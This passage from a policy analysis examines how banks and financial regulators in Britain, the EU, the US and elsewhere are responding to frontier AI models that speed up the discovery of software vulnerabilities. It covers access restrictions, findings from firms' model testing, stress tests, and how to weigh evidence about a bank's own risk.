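The two approaches involve much the same work for banks. The ECB's lets supervisors learn which banks lack a credible plan and follow up on their progress. Voluntary practices are easier to revise when the models change, and they let a small bank start with its worst weakness. But a bank that patches slowly can ignore voluntary advice, so British supervisors will have to find such banks through their ordinary inspections.

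In the United States, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked supervisors in May to follow developments closely, talk to banks of every size and review their own rules. Crisanto and colleagues report that in June she told Congress that the models had dramatically sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking. She also wanted banks to have flexibility in how they adopted AI.

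New York's Department of Financial Services gave more practical guidance on reducing the number of systems attackers can reach, detecting attacks and recovering from them. In June, President Trump ordered a clearinghouse, which is now called Gold Eagle. The same order gives eligible operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, more access to government security tools.

### Who gets the best models?

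Banks outside the US also face the risk of the US government cutting off their access to American models. Australia's banking regulator, APRA, calls this "sovereign access" risk and lists it beside cyber attacks and reliance on a few suppliers.

The US order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the danger was real. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again before lifting the order completely. European banks had to wait. The ESRB responded by urging the EU to build its own capacity and expertise.

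The European Commission chose a quicker remedy. Linklaters (2026) reports that the Commission planned to write a blueprint by the end of the year, setting out how AI developers could give EU organisations access to advanced models for cyber defence. But a blueprint cannot override an American export order.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the best closed models are. Banks without Mythos Preview could turn to GLM-5.3 at the end of August, although they would have to run it securely and check what it found. The wait until then is serious if attackers already have a better model, but less so if they have to wait for the same release.

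### What banks found when they tested the models

The best public account comes from an FCA review of how financial firms were using frontier models for security. Firms reported that the models found weaknesses faster than staff could deal with them. Experts eventually dismissed a substantial share of the findings, but the genuine ones still put considerable pressure on the people who had to repair and test the systems.

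Several firms also had to change how they prioritized fixes, because the models could combine flaws rated low-severity into a route through a bank's systems. A minor flaw on that route may be more urgent than a severe one that no attacker can reach, so these firms began to ask which important service an attack would interrupt.

Firms said that a model's value to them depended more on the tools, checks, permissions and people around it than on which model it was. This resembles AISLE's slogan, but the firms were judging whether a model helped them reduce risk, not whether it could find particular flaws. Even an excellent list of flaws is of little use to a bank that doesn't know which of its systems contain the affected code or who must fix it.

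The FCA's review summarises what firms told the regulator and gives no figures for how many flaws they found, how many were false alarms or how long repairs took. It also doesn't compare the models with the scanners banks already use. The review is good evidence that repair is the bottleneck, which fits the experience of open-source projects, but it can't show how much worse a bank's position became in April.

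Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reports that banks in the United States, Europe and Japan have been fixing flaws that AI tools found, including some in old systems. Smaller banks rely on what larger ones share. Crisanto and colleagues found that some large financial institutions consider the threat potentially systemic, while others think their existing risk management can cope.

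In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. 64% said awareness of frontier AI had increased management attention most in finding and patching vulnerabilities. These answers show that managers are taking the subject seriously, but they don't measure the risk itself.

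### Exercises and stress tests

An exercise can show whether a bank could keep operating during an attack, which a scan of its code cannot. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes several in Britain:

- In October an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.
- In December financial authorities were due to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once.
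- In 2027 the Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its stress test of operational resilience.

The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme in which authorised testers attack financial firms using the methods of real attackers. The October simulation seems to have no published results. It concerned the loss of a shared supplier, so its findings would be useful whether an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a faulty update caused the loss.

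The 2027 test could provide the missing evidence if the Bank measures how quickly firms notice an intruder, contain the damage and restore payments. If the Bank assumes in its scenario that AI breaks into many banks at once, the test will show how well they recover but not how likely such an attack is.

### Which evidence tells a bank about its own risk?

*Frontier and agentic AI*, by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and a Cambridge research initiative, argues that regulators should ask both what AI systems can do and whether those abilities could materially affect critical financial services. Much of the evidence that officials cited in 2026 covers only what the systems can do.

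| Evidence | What it tells a bank | Weight for the bank's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its own patch times on exposed systems | How long attackers have to use a published flaw | High |
| Reviewed scans of its own code | Which real flaws it has, and who could reach them | High |
| A map of its suppliers and theirs | Which failures would hit many services at once | High |
| Attacks by testers on its defended network | Whether staff and controls stop an intruder | High |
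| Incident reports from financial firms | Whether trouble is becoming more common | Moderate |
| Models' results on undefended networks | What an attacker might manage if nobody responds | Low |
| Counts of flaws in open-source software | How much patching may lie ahead | Low, until matched with the bank's own software |

Patch times are useful only if the bank breaks them down by system. An average of 20 days could mean that every system takes 20 days to patch, or that office laptops take two days and the payment gateway takes two months. The second case is more dangerous. The bank should also measure to the day it confirmed that the fix was working on every affected machine, not the day somebody approved it.

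A scan of the bank's own code needs similar care. If a model reports 1,000 suspected flaws and experts confirm 200, the bank still has to find out how many of the 200 an outsider could reach. Ten reachable flaws in the system that approves transfers matter more than 190 in a program only three employees can open.

EU banks already keep a register of their suppliers under DORA, but the ESRB warns that it may miss companies further down the chain. Two cloud services may depend on the same open-source component, so a bank that uses one as a backup for the other could lose both. Some institutions don't have to keep a register, which makes it harder for supervisors to see how many would fail together.

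Authorised attacks on a real, defended network come closest to measuring the danger, because they include the bank's own security team, alarms and mistakes. AISI's simulated networks have no security team, so their results justify testing a bank's defences against these models but can't replace that test.

Incident reports are useful but hard to interpret. In October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly total in five years, 52% above the previous 18-month peak. That is consistent with the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. But one month is too short to establish a trend, a single incident at a shared supplier can inflate the total, as happened in Japan, and the total does not show how many incidents involved AI.

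Counts of new vulnerabilities are the easiest figures to find, but they are also among the easiest to misuse. A single flaw in the program a bank uses to receive payments could be critical, while a thousand flaws in software it doesn't run add nothing to its risk. A bank with an accurate list of its software can make the public count useful by checking which of the flaws it has.

### Measures that make sense either way

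A bank can justify the following without deciding whether the models are a step change:

- keep an accurate list of its systems, software and suppliers
- take unnecessary systems off the internet and patch the remaining exposed ones first
- fix the weaknesses that inspectors have already reported
- limit what each user and program can reach
- practise restoring services from backups, including after the loss of a major supplier
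- replace unsupported technology, or isolate it where replacement is impractical

These measures work against stolen passwords and faulty updates as well as AI-built exploits. Abrupt AI progress would make them more urgent and could justify spending more on them, but the reason for taking them would be the same.

Faster detection also belongs on this list. According to figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite from CrowdStrike, which sells security services, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. A bank that took two hours to respond was already too slow before Mythos Preview. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury therefore advised firms to consider automated defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks. Automatically isolating a single suspicious laptop makes sense on either view, because isolating one by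 mistake does little harm.

### Measures that depend on an abrupt change

If a bank lets a program disconnect a payment system without human approval, a false alarm could cause the outage the bank is trying to prevent. The risk would be justified only if attacks on important systems had become both frequent and too fast for people to stop. A bank could learn more about the speed of attacks from authorised tests on its own network, and about their frequency from incident reports.

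The same applies to installing every patch immediately. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, wants supervisors to tolerate more planned downtime so that banks can patch sooner. The extra downtime is reasonable for a serious flaw in an exposed system. Allowing it for every flaw would require evidence that the daily chance of a break-in had risen sharply across a bank's systems. So far attackers have used only a small fraction of newly disclosed flaws.

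Supervisors face a similar choice when banks ask for relief. Postponing a questionnaire does little harm and frees specialists at once. Postponing penetration tests, as AFME asked, would free more specialists but remove some of the best evidence about whether a bank can withstand an attack. A short delay could be right if staff were repairing flaws that attackers were about to use. But if the models are improving gradually, banks will need to make repairs for years, and supervisors would have no obvious date for resuming the tests.

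Whether the newest restricted model is worth a high price also depends on how far it outperforms cheaper ones. It is worth more if it finds flaws in a bank's systems that cheaper models miss and the bank has staff free to fix them. A bank can check both by running the new model and a cheaper one on the same part of its code with equal budgets, then counting the flaws it confirms and repairs from each. If its staff are already months behind on repairs, hiring another engineer may reduce its risk more than buying a better model.
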